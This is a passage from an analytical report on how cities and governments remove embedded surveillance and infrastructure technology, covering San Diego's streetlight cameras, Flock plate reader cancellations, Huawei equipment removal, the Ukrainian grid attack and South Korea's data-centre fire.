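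The largest system to be removed was the Covid health codes. Hangzhou was the first city to use them, in February 2020, and linked them to its citizen card, which serves as a bus pass and medical insurance card. Tsai and colleagues describe how people whose codes showed a high risk of infection couldn't board a bus. When China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, the national app that recorded people's travel history shut down within days. Local governments withdrew their codes over the following months, and in March 2023 Wuxi announced that it had destroyed a first batch of about a billion Covid records.

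Almost everybody had used the health codes every day, but they were fairly easy to remove because buses and shops had worked without them before 2020 and the central government had abandoned the policy they served. However, nobody outside the government could check whether every copy of the data had been deleted.

Public anger can sometimes influence these decisions. In May 2020 Hangzhou's health commission proposed a permanent health code that would score people on things such as sleep and drinking. Many people objected online, and the city never introduced it. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, in central China, turned the health codes of a troubled bank's customers red to keep them from withdrawing their money. Protests followed, and the city's disciplinary authorities later punished five officials. The authorities corrected the abuse, but the code system stayed in use for another six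 months.

Courts have a narrower role. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had required visitors to register their faces, and judges ordered the park to delete his facial and fingerprint data. One person can therefore get a business to delete data, but a lawsuit against a whole city platform would be much harder, partly because the ordinance makes the platform official policy. Legislators have also set some limits. In October 2020, amid public concern about facial recognition, Hangzhou banned housing compounds from requiring residents to give biometric data to enter, according to Xinhua's *Compulsory use of bioinformation prohibited in east China city* (2020). The compounds must therefore keep a manual way in as a fallback.

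### Entrenched or hollow?

Nearly 500 Chinese cities have adopted some kind of smart-city technology, and scholars disagree about how much their officials depend on it. Wang and colleagues present Hangzhou's platform as a lasting change in how the city governs itself. If they are right, removing the platform would disrupt many services at once.

Tsai and colleagues found that officials use city brains selectively. Because appraisals reward social stability most, officials use the data for policing and disease control and pay less attention to areas such as welfare and schools. Tsai and colleagues also doubt that the technology works well in emergencies. When torrential rain hit Zhengzhou in July 2021, the city's high-tech flood control systems performed badly and many people died, partly because departments still didn't share information well. The researchers interviewed few people, mostly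 in one prosperous city, and don't claim that their findings apply everywhere. But a poorer city, with less money for staff and maintenance, seems more likely to have a platform that few people use.

Zheng Lei, Zhang Hong and Wang Xiang (2022) organised expert focus groups for *城市数字治理的期望与担忧*. Some of the Chinese scholars who took part worried that digital city government was impractical and remote from real needs, while others worried that it would weaken the role of people and entrench outdated ways of working. Zhang, Jin and Leng (2020), who studied Hangzhou's City Brain during the pandemic, argued that public values should guide such systems, rather than administrative efficiency.

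A platform can be little used and still hard to close. As long as uploads count towards promotion, departments will keep sending data whether or not anyone uses it, so the platform could look busy for years even though closing it would do little harm. The city's logs of which departments open which data, and what they do next, would be far better evidence of this than the number of uploads.

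## What happens when a city tries to switch off a system it has installed?

American cities offer more direct evidence than Chinese ones about switching a system off, because hundreds of US local governments have recently tried to do it. Most wanted to get rid of license plate readers. San Diego has twice decided to stop using its streetlight cameras, which kept recording after the first decision.

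### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016 San Diego's council approved a $30 million contract with a subsidiary of General Electric to fit streetlights with sensors. Officials presented the lights as energy savers and, according to the local news site Voice of San Diego, expected the savings to pay for the programme. Staff could dim or brighten the lamps remotely, and the sensors would count cars, bicycles and pedestrians and measure air quality. The units also contained cameras. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) says the contract covered about 4,000 lights, while *Three years after deactivation, smart streetlights are back in San Diego* (Wray, 2023) says the city began installing 3,200 in 2017.

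Goodman and Paul, information law researchers at Rutgers University, found that the contract had allowed for police use from the start. It covered photos and video, and it gave the supplier ownership of all "processed data". Council members approved it without asking about surveillance. The police first used the footage in a murder investigation in 2018 and got direct access to the network later that year. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, they used the network at least 35 times in five days. Collingridge thought people usually learn about a technology's harms too late. In San Diego, a careful reader of the contract could have foreseen the main objection in 2016, but nobody had the job of looking for it.

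By the summer of 2020 the city was in a weak position. In May Ubicquia, a Florida company, had bought the streetlight platform from General Electric's successor, leaving the city with a supplier it had not chosen. The contract expired in June, the city still owed money for the previous year, and the council refused to fund the programme. City staff then made three requests.

| Date in 2020 | What city staff asked for | What they got |
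|---|---|---|
| Late June | Turn everything off | Ubicquia stopped the traffic and environmental data but left the cameras on for the police, free of charge |
| 9 September | Cut off access to the network | AT&T closed the data link and Ubicquia removed the city's credentials, but the cameras kept recording |
| 14 September | Stop keeping footage on the devices | Ubicquia refused until the city paid its bill |

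After the first request, the city lost the planning data it had bought the system to collect but kept the police video, which officials had not mentioned publicly when they proposed the lights. Ubicquia's chief executive, Ian Aaron, said most of his customers wanted more video. Kevin Faulconer, then the mayor, accepted the free offer because he thought the footage helped the police.

In September Faulconer ordered staff to end access after all. But the cameras and the lamps shared a power supply, and cutting it would have left hundreds of streetlights dark, Voice of San Diego reported, citing the city's emails. The cameras also had no software switch. "The units were not designed for this originally," Aaron wrote. He said his engineers could write one, but reminded the city that it had no agreement with the company. The proposed new contract included $771,480 for the previous year's service.

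The cameras therefore kept storing footage for five days before deleting it. The city said only Ubicquia could decrypt the recordings. Campaigners had got much of what they wanted, since the police could no longer watch, but residents had to rely on the company's assurances about the footage it still held.

The cameras were add-ons in principle, since a streetlight doesn't need a camera to give light. But they shared a power circuit with the lamps, so the city couldn't cut their power without turning off the lights, which made them as hard to switch off as built-in equipment. A separate circuit or an off switch in the software would have avoided this. Without either, the remaining option was to send crews to remove the devices from the poles.

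Aaron also argued that the cameras had helped to solve more than 380 violent crimes in two years. The police department's log does not support that figure. Voice of San Diego counted at least 392 uses since August 2018, some of them for vandalism and illegal dumping, and investigators had marked 29 per cent as "not helpful". That leaves about 280 that could have helped with any kind of crime. If even half of those did help, the benefit would be real but far smaller than the company claimed.

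The switch-off lasted a little over three years. In November 2023 the council approved a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, its existing supplier, for 500 new streetlight cameras paired with plate readers from Flock Safety. Wray reports a starting cost of about $3.5 million and then $2 million a year, or roughly $11.5 million in total. The city could not reactivate the old sensors because their maintenance had stopped. A privacy board that the city had created under a new surveillance ordinance recommended against the new cameras, but the council had the final say.

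On 16 November 2026 the council changed its mind again and voted 7–0 to end its contract with Flock. Some speakers at the meeting came dressed as *Star Wars* characters, according to *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (McWhinney, 2026). *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) reports that the decision covers the streetlight cameras as well as the automated licence plate readers (ALPRs). *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (NBC 7 San Diego, 2026) reports that several members had switched sides around the time the city learned that a police officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence.

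The mayor can veto the council's decision, according to *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (Bowen, 2026). If the decision stands, staff will again have to get the cameras switched off, which the city failed to do in 2020. The original plan was to make San Diego the world's largest smart-city platform, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (PANA, 2026), a newspaper history reposted by a local campaign group.

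### Counting the cancellations

San Diego is one of several places that have cancelled contracts with Flock, which rents license plate readers to police forces across the United States. Flock installs and owns the cameras, and the subscription covers both the cameras and the software for searching their logs. Police forces can also search one another's logs, nationwide if their settings allow it.

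The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm, counted 284 local governments that cancelled or declined to renew a plate reader contract between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. The institute is suing over the cameras in two cities, so it benefits from a large number. But the list is easy to check, because each entry gives a place, a date and a link to a source, and almost all give a reason.

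The institute counts decisions, so its total overstates how many places have taken cameras down. It includes governments that cancelled before the cameras were up, such as Siskiyou County in California, and others whose contracts run into 2027, such as Richmond, Virginia. Two cities, Newburgh in New York and Newport in Kentucky, appear twice. In Asheville, North Carolina, the council cancelled its contract, but other local governments still have cameras in the city.

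The institute's total also leaves out governments that only paused their cameras or changed suppliers. It doesn't include Plymouth, Minnesota, whose council voted to leave in September 2026, or San Diego, which voted after the count.

Secure Justice, a privacy group in the San Francisco Bay Area, keeps a separate count that includes suspensions and goes back to 2021. It had reached 214 by the end of August 2026, with 90 of those in August alone, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). According to the notes to Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker*, the dates mark the vote or announcement, not the day the cameras were switched off. The institute's list shows a similar acceleration, with 21 entries for all of 2025 and 30 for the first three weeks of October 2026.

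The number of places that use the cameras is harder to find. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reproduces an email in which the founders write of "thousands of communities". The company's publicity in 2025 gave a figure of more than 5,000, and 284 would be about 6 per cent of that. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, about one customer in seven would have left. The comparison is rough, because Flock may count private customers as communities, but most places that had the cameras have evidently kept them.

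### Why governments cancelled, and why some didn't

The reason officials gave most often was residents' objections, usually about privacy. Several cities left after learning that federal immigration officers had searched their logs. In Stow, Massachusetts, the police chief cancelled after officers misused the system, and Cumberland, Rhode Island, left after a lawsuit over a false arrest. Rowan County, North Carolina, thought it had better uses for the money. The sheriff of St. Louis County, Minnesota, gave up after thieves stole half the county's cameras.

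Mountain View, California, tried to limit the system before removing it. Its police chief set up a pilot programme that ruled out immigration enforcement and sharing with other states, but the software did not enforce those rules, according to Lee in *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*. The city's policy covered two of the lighter steps, adjusting and overruling, but it failed because nobody could see that the settings didn't match it until the police ran their own audit of the searches.

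State governments forced some of the decisions. Florida's transport department revoked the permits for plate readers on state roads, so local governments could not keep cameras there even if they wanted to. Leon County and at least three of its neighbours then ended their contracts. In Texas, the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology. Plano disabled its cameras, the city of Hewitt ended its contract, and Stephens County dropped its plan to install any. Florida could act without negotiating with Flock because the state controlled the roadside, much as Waterfront Toronto could refuse Sidewalk Labs because it owned the land.

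The police have a serious case for the cameras. Dunwoody, an Atlanta suburb of 51,000 people, has used them since 2019. Its council delayed the renewal twice, then approved it after negotiating more safeguards. Lee reports that 85 per cent of the city's crime happens in its commercial core, and that the mayor blames shoplifting for store closures and the loss of hundreds of jobs. Dunwoody officials say the cameras have helped solve crimes and recover stolen cars. Flock's founders say they hear from a grateful crime victim every day.

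None of this shows how many crimes would go unsolved without the cameras. Richmond's police chief reported a fall in murders while defending the technology (King, 2026, *Avula explains decision not to renew Flock contract in Richmond*), but murders can fall for many reasons. Researchers could now run a better test by comparing how many crimes the police solve in places that cancelled and places that kept the cameras, though towns that chose to cancel may differ in other ways that affect crime. Florida's counties would make a cleaner comparison because the state made the choice for many of them.

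Some cities object to the supplier, not to plate readers. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, decided not to renew its contract with Flock and gave its police 120 days to find a company that would let the city control access to its data. Others have ruled out a replacement. Tempe, Arizona, announced that it would not look for another supplier, and Englewood, Colorado, rejected cameras from Axon, a Flock competitor, in the same vote that ended its Flock contract.

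### Cameras that stayed up or came back

Dayton, Ohio, found that it had been sharing license plate data for immigration enforcement, apparently by accident. It paid $30,000 for an audit, then covered its Flock cameras with black trash bags. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that the police were unsure whether the cameras were still active, and that the city didn't seem to know whether its contract allowed it to take them down. Evanston, Illinois, had covered its cameras in late 2025 while it waited for Flock to collect them. At least half a dozen other towns have since done the same.

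A bag over a camera costs almost nothing and, unlike a software switch, lets residents see that the camera is blocked. It would be useless on a device the city still needs for anything else.

In Surprise, Arizona, many cameras were still standing more than a month after the city ended its contract with Flock and told the company to remove them, according to *Surprise residents question why Flock cameras remain up* (Kristianto, 2026).

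Cambridge, Massachusetts, took down its 16 Flock license plate cameras in late October 2025. A month later, Flock notified the city that its technicians had installed two more. The City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025) attributes this to an outstanding work order that should have been cancelled along with the account. The city seems to have accepted that this was a mistake, but still called it a material breach of trust and of the agreement. Cambridge had not ended the contract when it took down the first 16 cameras, but did so after the two new ones were installed. Those have also been removed.

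Something similar happened in Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis, as Feder (2026) describes in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*. Feder has a personal stake, because police wrongly stopped him and his wife after Flock cameras had tracked their car for days. The council voted on 22 September to end its contract with Flock. The next morning the police suspended their Flock accounts and notified the company, and they later sent a formal letter. After more than a week without a reply from Flock's head office or lawyers, the police chief told his staff to unplug the cameras. They could not simply remove them, because Flock owned them.

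*Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged* (Feder, 2026) reports that on 4 November a contractor put up a new camera where the police had unplugged one, and said that the old one was "broken". Flock had not commented when the article appeared. The simplest explanation is the one from Cambridge. If a company sends out repair crews whenever a camera stops responding, a camera that the police have unplugged looks faulty until somebody updates the records. *Flock cameras reinstalled in Dayton despite city officials telling them not to* (Hunter, 2026) reports that Flock also reinstalled cameras in Dayton, Minnesota (not Dayton, Ohio), although the city had put its programme on hold.

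Residents may reasonably doubt that it was a mistake each time. But a clerical cause would be worrying too, because it would mean that a council's vote has no effect on the street until it reaches the supplier's maintenance schedule. The city can check whether the vote has taken effect by sending somebody to look at the poles a month later.

Many removals were quicker. Nantucket's cameras came down immediately after the vote. In Mountain View, the police chief turned off all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and the council ended the contract 22 days later, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). The police there could stop the cameras without waiting for the council or the company.

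### Network effects in reverse

The increasing returns that Arthur described draw police forces into a shared network, and Richmond's case suggests that the network also becomes less useful to its members as others leave. In October 2026 the mayor, Danny Avula, announced that the city would not renew its contract for Flock cameras, calling them "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them, according to the Institute for Justice. Neighbouring Henrico County had announced its own exit four days earlier (Moomaw, 2026, *After Henrico drops Flock cameras, Avula says Richmond won’t renew contract either*).

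Such a process could empty a whole network. Suppose ten neighbouring police forces share one. The least keen force values its own cameras at 3, the next at 4 and so on up to 12, and each other member adds 1 to the value of belonging. The burden of membership, counting both the fee and the trouble with voters, is 12. The least keen force gets 3 + 9 = 12, just enough to stay, and the others get more. Then a scandal raises the burden to 13. The least keen force leaves. The next now gets only 4 + 8 = 12, so it leaves too, and the rest follow one by one in the same way.

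The result changes if the forces differ more. Suppose their own cameras are worth 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 21. The first force leaves after the scandal, but the second gets 5 + 8 = 13 and stays, as do the rest. A network can therefore lose one member or all of them after the same scandal, and an outsider could not tell from the first departure which will happen.

There is little evidence that this is happening to Flock. Officials elsewhere have mostly cited privacy, trust or money rather than a loss of useful data. Neighbours may also leave together because they read the same news, or because one council's vote makes the next one politically safer. Five local governments in Wisconsin left through a joint statement after learning that their data had gone out of state, which is a shared grievance rather than a chain reaction. Avula also raised privacy, which he said the city had to weigh against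 the plate readers' help in solving crimes.

Richmond may keep the technology. *Richmond is Dropping Flock, But the Technology Could Remain* (Harris, 2026) reports that the city's contract with Flock runs until July 2027 and that the mayor is considering an alternative that would keep the data inside Virginia. The police chief wants to keep plate readers. *Mayor, police chief say they hope to find ‘middle ground’* (Vogelsong, 2026) also reports that the city has not ruled out another company. If several Virginia governments chose the same replacement, the increasing returns would start again with a different supplier.

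The benefits and harms of a national network also fall unevenly. Bridgewater, a small town in Virginia, cancelled after journalists revealed that police across the country had searched its data millions of times. The searches may well have helped the other forces, but Bridgewater had to answer to its residents for them. A town like that has a good reason to leave even if the network as a whole does more good than harm.

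The wave has hurt the supplier. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Flock announced 391 job cuts, about 28 per cent of its staff, after growing more slowly than it expected. Flock also promised a product to prevent misuse of the cameras, but did not explain how it would work. The company is still growing, so the network is probably not collapsing. But a city that keeps its cameras now depends on a company under strain, and should know who would maintain or collect them if that company failed.

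### Earlier studies of cancelled algorithms

Researchers had studied cancelled systems before this wave, though mostly software in government offices. In 2022 Joanna Redden and colleagues published *Automating Public Services*, a study of 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Among other tasks, the systems flagged possible welfare fraud, assessed risks to children and predicted crime. The reasons for cancelling them included doubts about whether a system worked, legal challenges, protests and critical press coverage, often in combination.

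*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Nari Johnson and colleagues, 2024) analyses 40 cases in which an organisation stopped designing or using an algorithm because of the harm it did or might do. It identifies six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Somebody notices a problem, works out its cause and publicises it. The critics and the organisation then argue, the organisation decides what to do, and finally it stops using the system. The phases can repeat. San Diego reached a decision in 2020 but never quite reached the last phase, and three years later it was back in dialogue.

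The plate-reader cases fit most of this pattern. Press coverage, public pressure and doubts about results recur in both the studies and the institute's list. An office can usually drop a piece of software by having its staff stop using it, but the plate-reader cancellations show how much can go wrong between the decision to cancel and the actual shutdown when a system includes hardware on poles and somebody else owns it.

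Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done. Australia's government used an automated calculation, known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from people on welfare, and many of the debts were unlawful. It stopped raising debts this way and in 2020 promised to refund A$721 million. A city that removes its plate readers has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because other police forces may have kept copies of what they found in its logs.

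All three collections cover systems that somebody had stopped, so they can't show how often critics tried and failed to stop one, or how many officials wanted to abandon a system but decided it would cost too much. Johnson and colleagues also counted only systems that organisations dropped because of harm, which leaves out those dropped merely for being expensive or useless.

### Why plate readers are the easy case

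Most of the systems in this wave were easy to remove. Flock's customers rent their cameras, so a council that leaves has no expensive equipment to write off, and the company is supposed to take its hardware away. The cameras do one job and are separate from other city systems, so when police in Plymouth unplugged them, the traffic lights and water supply kept working. Officers lost a way of finding cars, but they still had witnesses, patrols and detective work. Many towns had also had the cameras for only a year or two, which is too short for staff to forget how they used to work.

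A city that had to remove the software that sets its traffic lights or balances its water pressure would have none of these advantages. It would need a replacement or a manual fallback ready on the day of the switch-off, and covering the equipment would not help. The closest case in this evidence is the switch-off that failed, in San Diego, where the cameras in the first set of streetlights shared a power supply with the lamps that residents needed.

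## What does it cost to strip equipment out of a live network?

San Diego couldn't cut the power to its cameras without darkening the street. Since 2020, mobile phone companies in several countries have faced a similar problem on a national scale. Governments feared that China could use equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, for spying or sabotage, so they ordered the phone companies to remove it even though it was carrying people's calls. These removals are the best-measured case of taking embedded equipment out of infrastructure.

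A mobile network resembles a city's systems in several ways. Its equipment lasts for years and is spread across thousands of sites, and customers must still be able to make emergency calls while crews replace it. It is also layered, with a core of central computers that route calls and data, a radio access network of antennas and base stations, and management software that controls both.

But most of what the operators removed was hardware, and rivals such as Ericsson and Nokia sell equipment that does the same job. The operators didn't have to give up automated call switching. Their experience shows what it costs to change supplier, but not what happens when a city switches off automation and has nothing to put in its place.

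### The American bill

The United States promised to pay its smaller carriers to remove, replace and destroy the equipment. In 2020 Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, $1.9 billion for this. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the carriers' approved estimates at $4.98 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* reports that each carrier therefore got about 39.5 per cent of its approved costs at first. The law still gave each carrier one year from its first payment to finish all the work.

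Congress filled the gap in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. In the spring of 2025 the FCC raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100 per cent of their estimates and set a new deadline of 8 May 2026. By mid-June 2026 carriers had certified that 53 of 126 projects, or 42 per cent, were finished. Six months earlier the figure had been 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the unfinished projects received extensions. The delay seems to have been due largely to the lack of money.

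The smaller carriers' cost estimates averaged at most about $38 million per project. The first payments covered 39.5 per cent of those estimates and could not exceed $1.9 billion, so the estimates totalled at most $4.81 billion across 126 projects. Each project is one application, and a carrier can file several.

Actual spending may turn out lower. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, 30 per cent of the estimates. But the finished projects may have been the smaller ones, or the invoices may be late.

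Carriers still at work have to report their difficulties every 90 days. In the latest round, about 35 per cent had trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 per cent six months earlier. About 15 per cent were short of workers, 15 per cent blamed the weather, and 11 per cent were waiting for permits or for access to leased sites or sites on federal land. Carriers stop reporting once they finish, so harder projects make up a growing share of the total, and a rise in these figures doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse.

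Proving that the equipment is gone is a separate job. A provider in Utah paid $11,000 after admitting it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old gear, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC has also proposed a $14,000 penalty against a company that refused to let inspectors into two of its premises. The programme covers only part of the problem. Congressional investigators found that Chinese telecom firms had kept footholds in American networks despite the federal crackdown, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*.

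### Britain's staged deadlines

The British government gave operators longer to remove the equipment and left them to pay for it. In early 2020 it planned to let them keep Huawei equipment in up to 35 per cent of the network outside the core. In July it banned Huawei from 5G, telling operators to stop buying the equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the ban to delay 5G by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*.

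Before the decision, Vodafone and BT told members of parliament that they needed at least five years to remove the equipment and that rushing would cause blackouts. Vodafone put its cost at "single figure billions" of pounds, according to ITPro's *Vodafone, BT*. Both companies were trying to prevent the removal, so they had good reason to make it sound hard.

BT put its own cost of meeting the 35 per cent cap at £500 million. Pocket-lint reports that BT kept this figure after the full ban because the 2027 deadline gave it enough time. A BT executive was still quoting £500 million about three years later, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. The actual cost may have matched the forecast, or BT may never have updated the figure.

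The core had an earlier deadline of January 2023. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*, meeting this date could have caused outages for a few operators because the pandemic and supply problems had delayed their work. They got until the end of December 2023, but BT missed that date too. By then more than 99 per cent of its core traffic ran on other equipment, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024). The remainder served 2G and 3G, the oldest services on the network (ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*), probably because a company has little reason to buy new equipment for services it expects to close.

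It is hard to tell from outside how close Britain is to finishing its removal of Huawei equipment. Ofcom, the British regulator, collects progress data from 35 providers, but its *Freedom of Information request* (2026) states that the responsible government department would hold any findings on whether they have complied. Tarre (2026) reports in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* that the work has taken longer than expected, and quotes a connectivity consultant who blames it for London's poor 5G. London's 5G may be slow for other reasons too, but a network could plausibly perform worse while crews are rebuilding it.

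### Germany's softer version

Germany acted four years after Britain and required less. In July 2024 the German Federal Ministry of the Interior (2024) announced contracts requiring Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica to stop using critical Huawei and ZTE components in their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 the operators must also replace the critical functions of the two firms' management systems in the rest of the 5G network.

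The first of these was easy because, according to Heise's *5G networks*, Huawei already played hardly any role in German cores. The second concerns the software that controls the antennas and base stations, so the antennas themselves can apparently stay. That matters a great deal for the cost, because Chinese equipment makes up about half of Germany's radio access network. An analyst quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024) expected operators to cover replacement costs from their routine upgrade budgets.

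So Germany kept its removal costs down partly by leaving much of the equipment in place. That makes sense if the danger lies in the control software, but if it lies in the hardware, or in depending on the company for spare parts, some of the danger remains.

### Europe's argument over a deadline

The European Union is debating whether to make removal compulsory everywhere. Its voluntary 2020 guidelines had uneven results, according to Euronews (2026). In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months after the EU publishes a list of high-risk suppliers to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

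The proposal isn't law yet, and governments have been softening it. By September they wanted the deadline to depend on the risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Around the end of November they reportedly feared Chinese retaliation and dropped a clause that would have let the EU designate whole countries as risks. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that regulators would instead assess individual companies and could still ban or remove equipment.

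The law also covers transport and energy, so it could eventually apply to the suppliers of a city's traffic or power systems. A decision made in Brussels might then force a council to remove equipment it is happy with.

Estimates of the cost differ widely. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, estimates up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure (Huang (2026), *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*). Drei, an Austrian operator, says that replacement would cost "several hundred million euros" for several thousand sites, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026). If that means €300 million and 3,000 sites, each site would cost €100,000, but the wording is so vague that the real figure could easily be half that or several times as much. Drei opposes a forced replacement, and Xinhua is a Chinese state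 agency, so neither has any reason to understate the cost.

### Forced removal and normal replacement

Operators replace equipment anyway when it wears out, so the added cost of a ban depends on how much of that replacement it brings forward. Suppose an operator has 1,000 base stations that cost €100,000 each and last ten years, with ages spread evenly. When the ban is announced, the operator stops buying the banned brand and replaces each station as it wears out. At the deadline, it removes any banned stations that are left.

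If the operator has five years to comply, half of the stations wear out on schedule before the deadline. The other 500 have an average of two and a half years left, a quarter of their total lifespan, so the operator loses a quarter of €50 million, or €12.5 million.

| Time allowed | Similar to | Stations removed early | Value thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | United States | 900 | €40.5 million |
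| 3 years | EU proposal | 700 | €24.5 million |
| 5 years | Germany, roughly | 500 | €12.5 million |
| 7 years | United Kingdom | 300 | €4.5 million |

On these assumptions, a one-year deadline wastes nine times as much as a seven-year one. This may explain how BT could keep its estimate at £500 million when the government went from a partial limit to a complete ban. The calculation leaves out overtime, testing and the higher prices suppliers can charge when every carrier orders at once, all of which probably make short deadlines even more expensive.

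The table may also help explain why estimates differ so much. With a three-year deadline, buying 1,000 new stations costs €100 million, but the ban wastes only €24.5 million of equipment. An estimate based on the whole purchase is about four times as high as one based only on the waste. GSMA Intelligence and the Commission may disagree for other reasons, but readers need to know which of the two an estimate covers.

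A slow removal leaves the equipment that worried the government in use for years, and it works only if old and new equipment can run side by side. Le Monde Informatique notes that operators must pay for integration and compatibility tests as well as the new equipment.

The speed of removal seems to have depended more on who paid than on the size of the bill. American carriers had a strict deadline and too little money, and most finished nothing until the government covered the shortfall. The FCC has since repaid its loan, helped by a June 2026 sale of radio frequencies that raised $3.572 billion. British and German operators paid for the work themselves, so they had good reason to ask for more time and fit it into their normal upgrades.

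### What this suggests for water, power and traffic

The telecom operators were replacing mostly hardware, so applying their experience to AI that controls a city's water, power or traffic is an inference. A city would probably spend less on equipment. If the software that balances water pressure runs in a control room, the city can replace it and keep every pump and valve, much as German operators can replace the management software and keep the antennas. If part of it runs in cabinets around the city, crews may have to visit each one, and access could again cause delays.

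Finding a substitute could be harder for a city than it was for the phone companies. An operator can replace a Huawei core with an Ericsson one, and engineers know how to test it. A program that has adapted to one city's pipes over ten years has no ready-made equivalent. A replacement would need the city's records and time to run alongside the old program while engineers compared the two. This work could easily cost more than the software itself.

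BT moved its customers to the new core in stages, and had moved about 90 per cent of its 5G data some months before the deadline. A city could likewise change its traffic software one group of junctions at a time, and perhaps its water software one pressure zone at a time. Changing the electricity software in stages would be harder because supply has to match demand across the whole grid at every moment.

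A city can also copy the cheapest part of the British timetable, which was to stop buying new equipment before removing the old. A council that has doubts about a supplier can require every new signal controller to work with other companies' software, then wait for the old ones to wear out. In the example above, this would replace 70 per cent of the equipment in seven years at almost no extra cost. It would be a mistake for a national government to order small towns to remove a system quickly without sending them the money, given how long the American programme stalled.

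The phone companies could take years to replace Huawei's equipment because it kept working in the meantime and governments were willing to accept the risk for a while. A city that finds its AI is letting water pressure drop at a hospital can't leave the program in charge for years. It needs a way to run the pumps manually that same day and until the replacement is finished.

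## Can people run city services again when the automation stops?

Crews can run a pump by hand only if it has a hand control and somebody knows how to use it. In December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within hours, because the switches could be closed by hand and the crews knew how to do it.

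*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reconstructs the attack. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. On the afternoon of 23 December they took over the control-room computers and used the operators' own software to open circuit breakers, the large switches that connect a substation to the grid. At least 27 substations lost power, and probably more, since one company alone reported 30. The attackers also wiped computers and overwrote the software in the devices that carry commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working screens.

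Crews could still close the breakers because the grid's designers had kept manual control. In the terms used earlier, the remote control was added-on. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, puts the outages at one to six hours and attributes the quick recovery to breakers that people could operate on site. But experts told Kim Zetter, who investigated the attack for *Wired* in 2016, that many American control systems had no manual backup.

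The companies had lost ordinary remote control, not AI, and the manual work was fairly simple. Crews could visit the thirty or so substations in an evening, and a trained electrician can close a breaker quickly. Nobody had to take over minute-by-minute decisions that a program had been making for ten years. Even so, the companies were still running their networks with restrictions two months later, and rebuilding all their computer systems took months.

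### A government without its computers

South Korea's government had far more to replace in September 2025, when a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs much of the country's online administration. The Korea Times' *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents* (2025) reports that workers had been moving 384 battery packs away from the servers to reduce the risk of fire. The fire lasted 22 hours. A year later, the national audit agency blamed unlicensed subcontractors who had worked without safety measures, and found that the centre had earlier refused a fire safety inspection (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026).

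The fire stopped 709 systems, and the government took 95 days to restore them all, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. People could not use the main government portal, mobile identity cards or the crematorium booking website, and businesses could not use the state's procurement system.

Very few of the systems had a working backup. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems in the first official count had a spare server ready to take over. None of the 96 that the fire destroyed had one. In 2008, the government planned to finish a dedicated backup centre in Gongju by 2012. It had still not opened when the fire broke out, and an official blamed budget limits for the lack of full duplication, according to Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered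 by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed*.

Officials fell back on in-person service, telephones and paper. On the first working day after the fire, residents went to a community centre in Seoul for documents they would normally have got online, and an official there listed the unavailable services on sticky notes. The trade ministry accepted applications by hand and sent its decisions on paper or by fax, according to Asia Business Daily's *Delays in Strategic Goods Export Reviews and Trade Administration*. The city of Seongnam took crematorium bookings by phone and in person, according to the same newspaper's *Seongnam City Activates Disaster and Safety Countermeasures Headquarters*.

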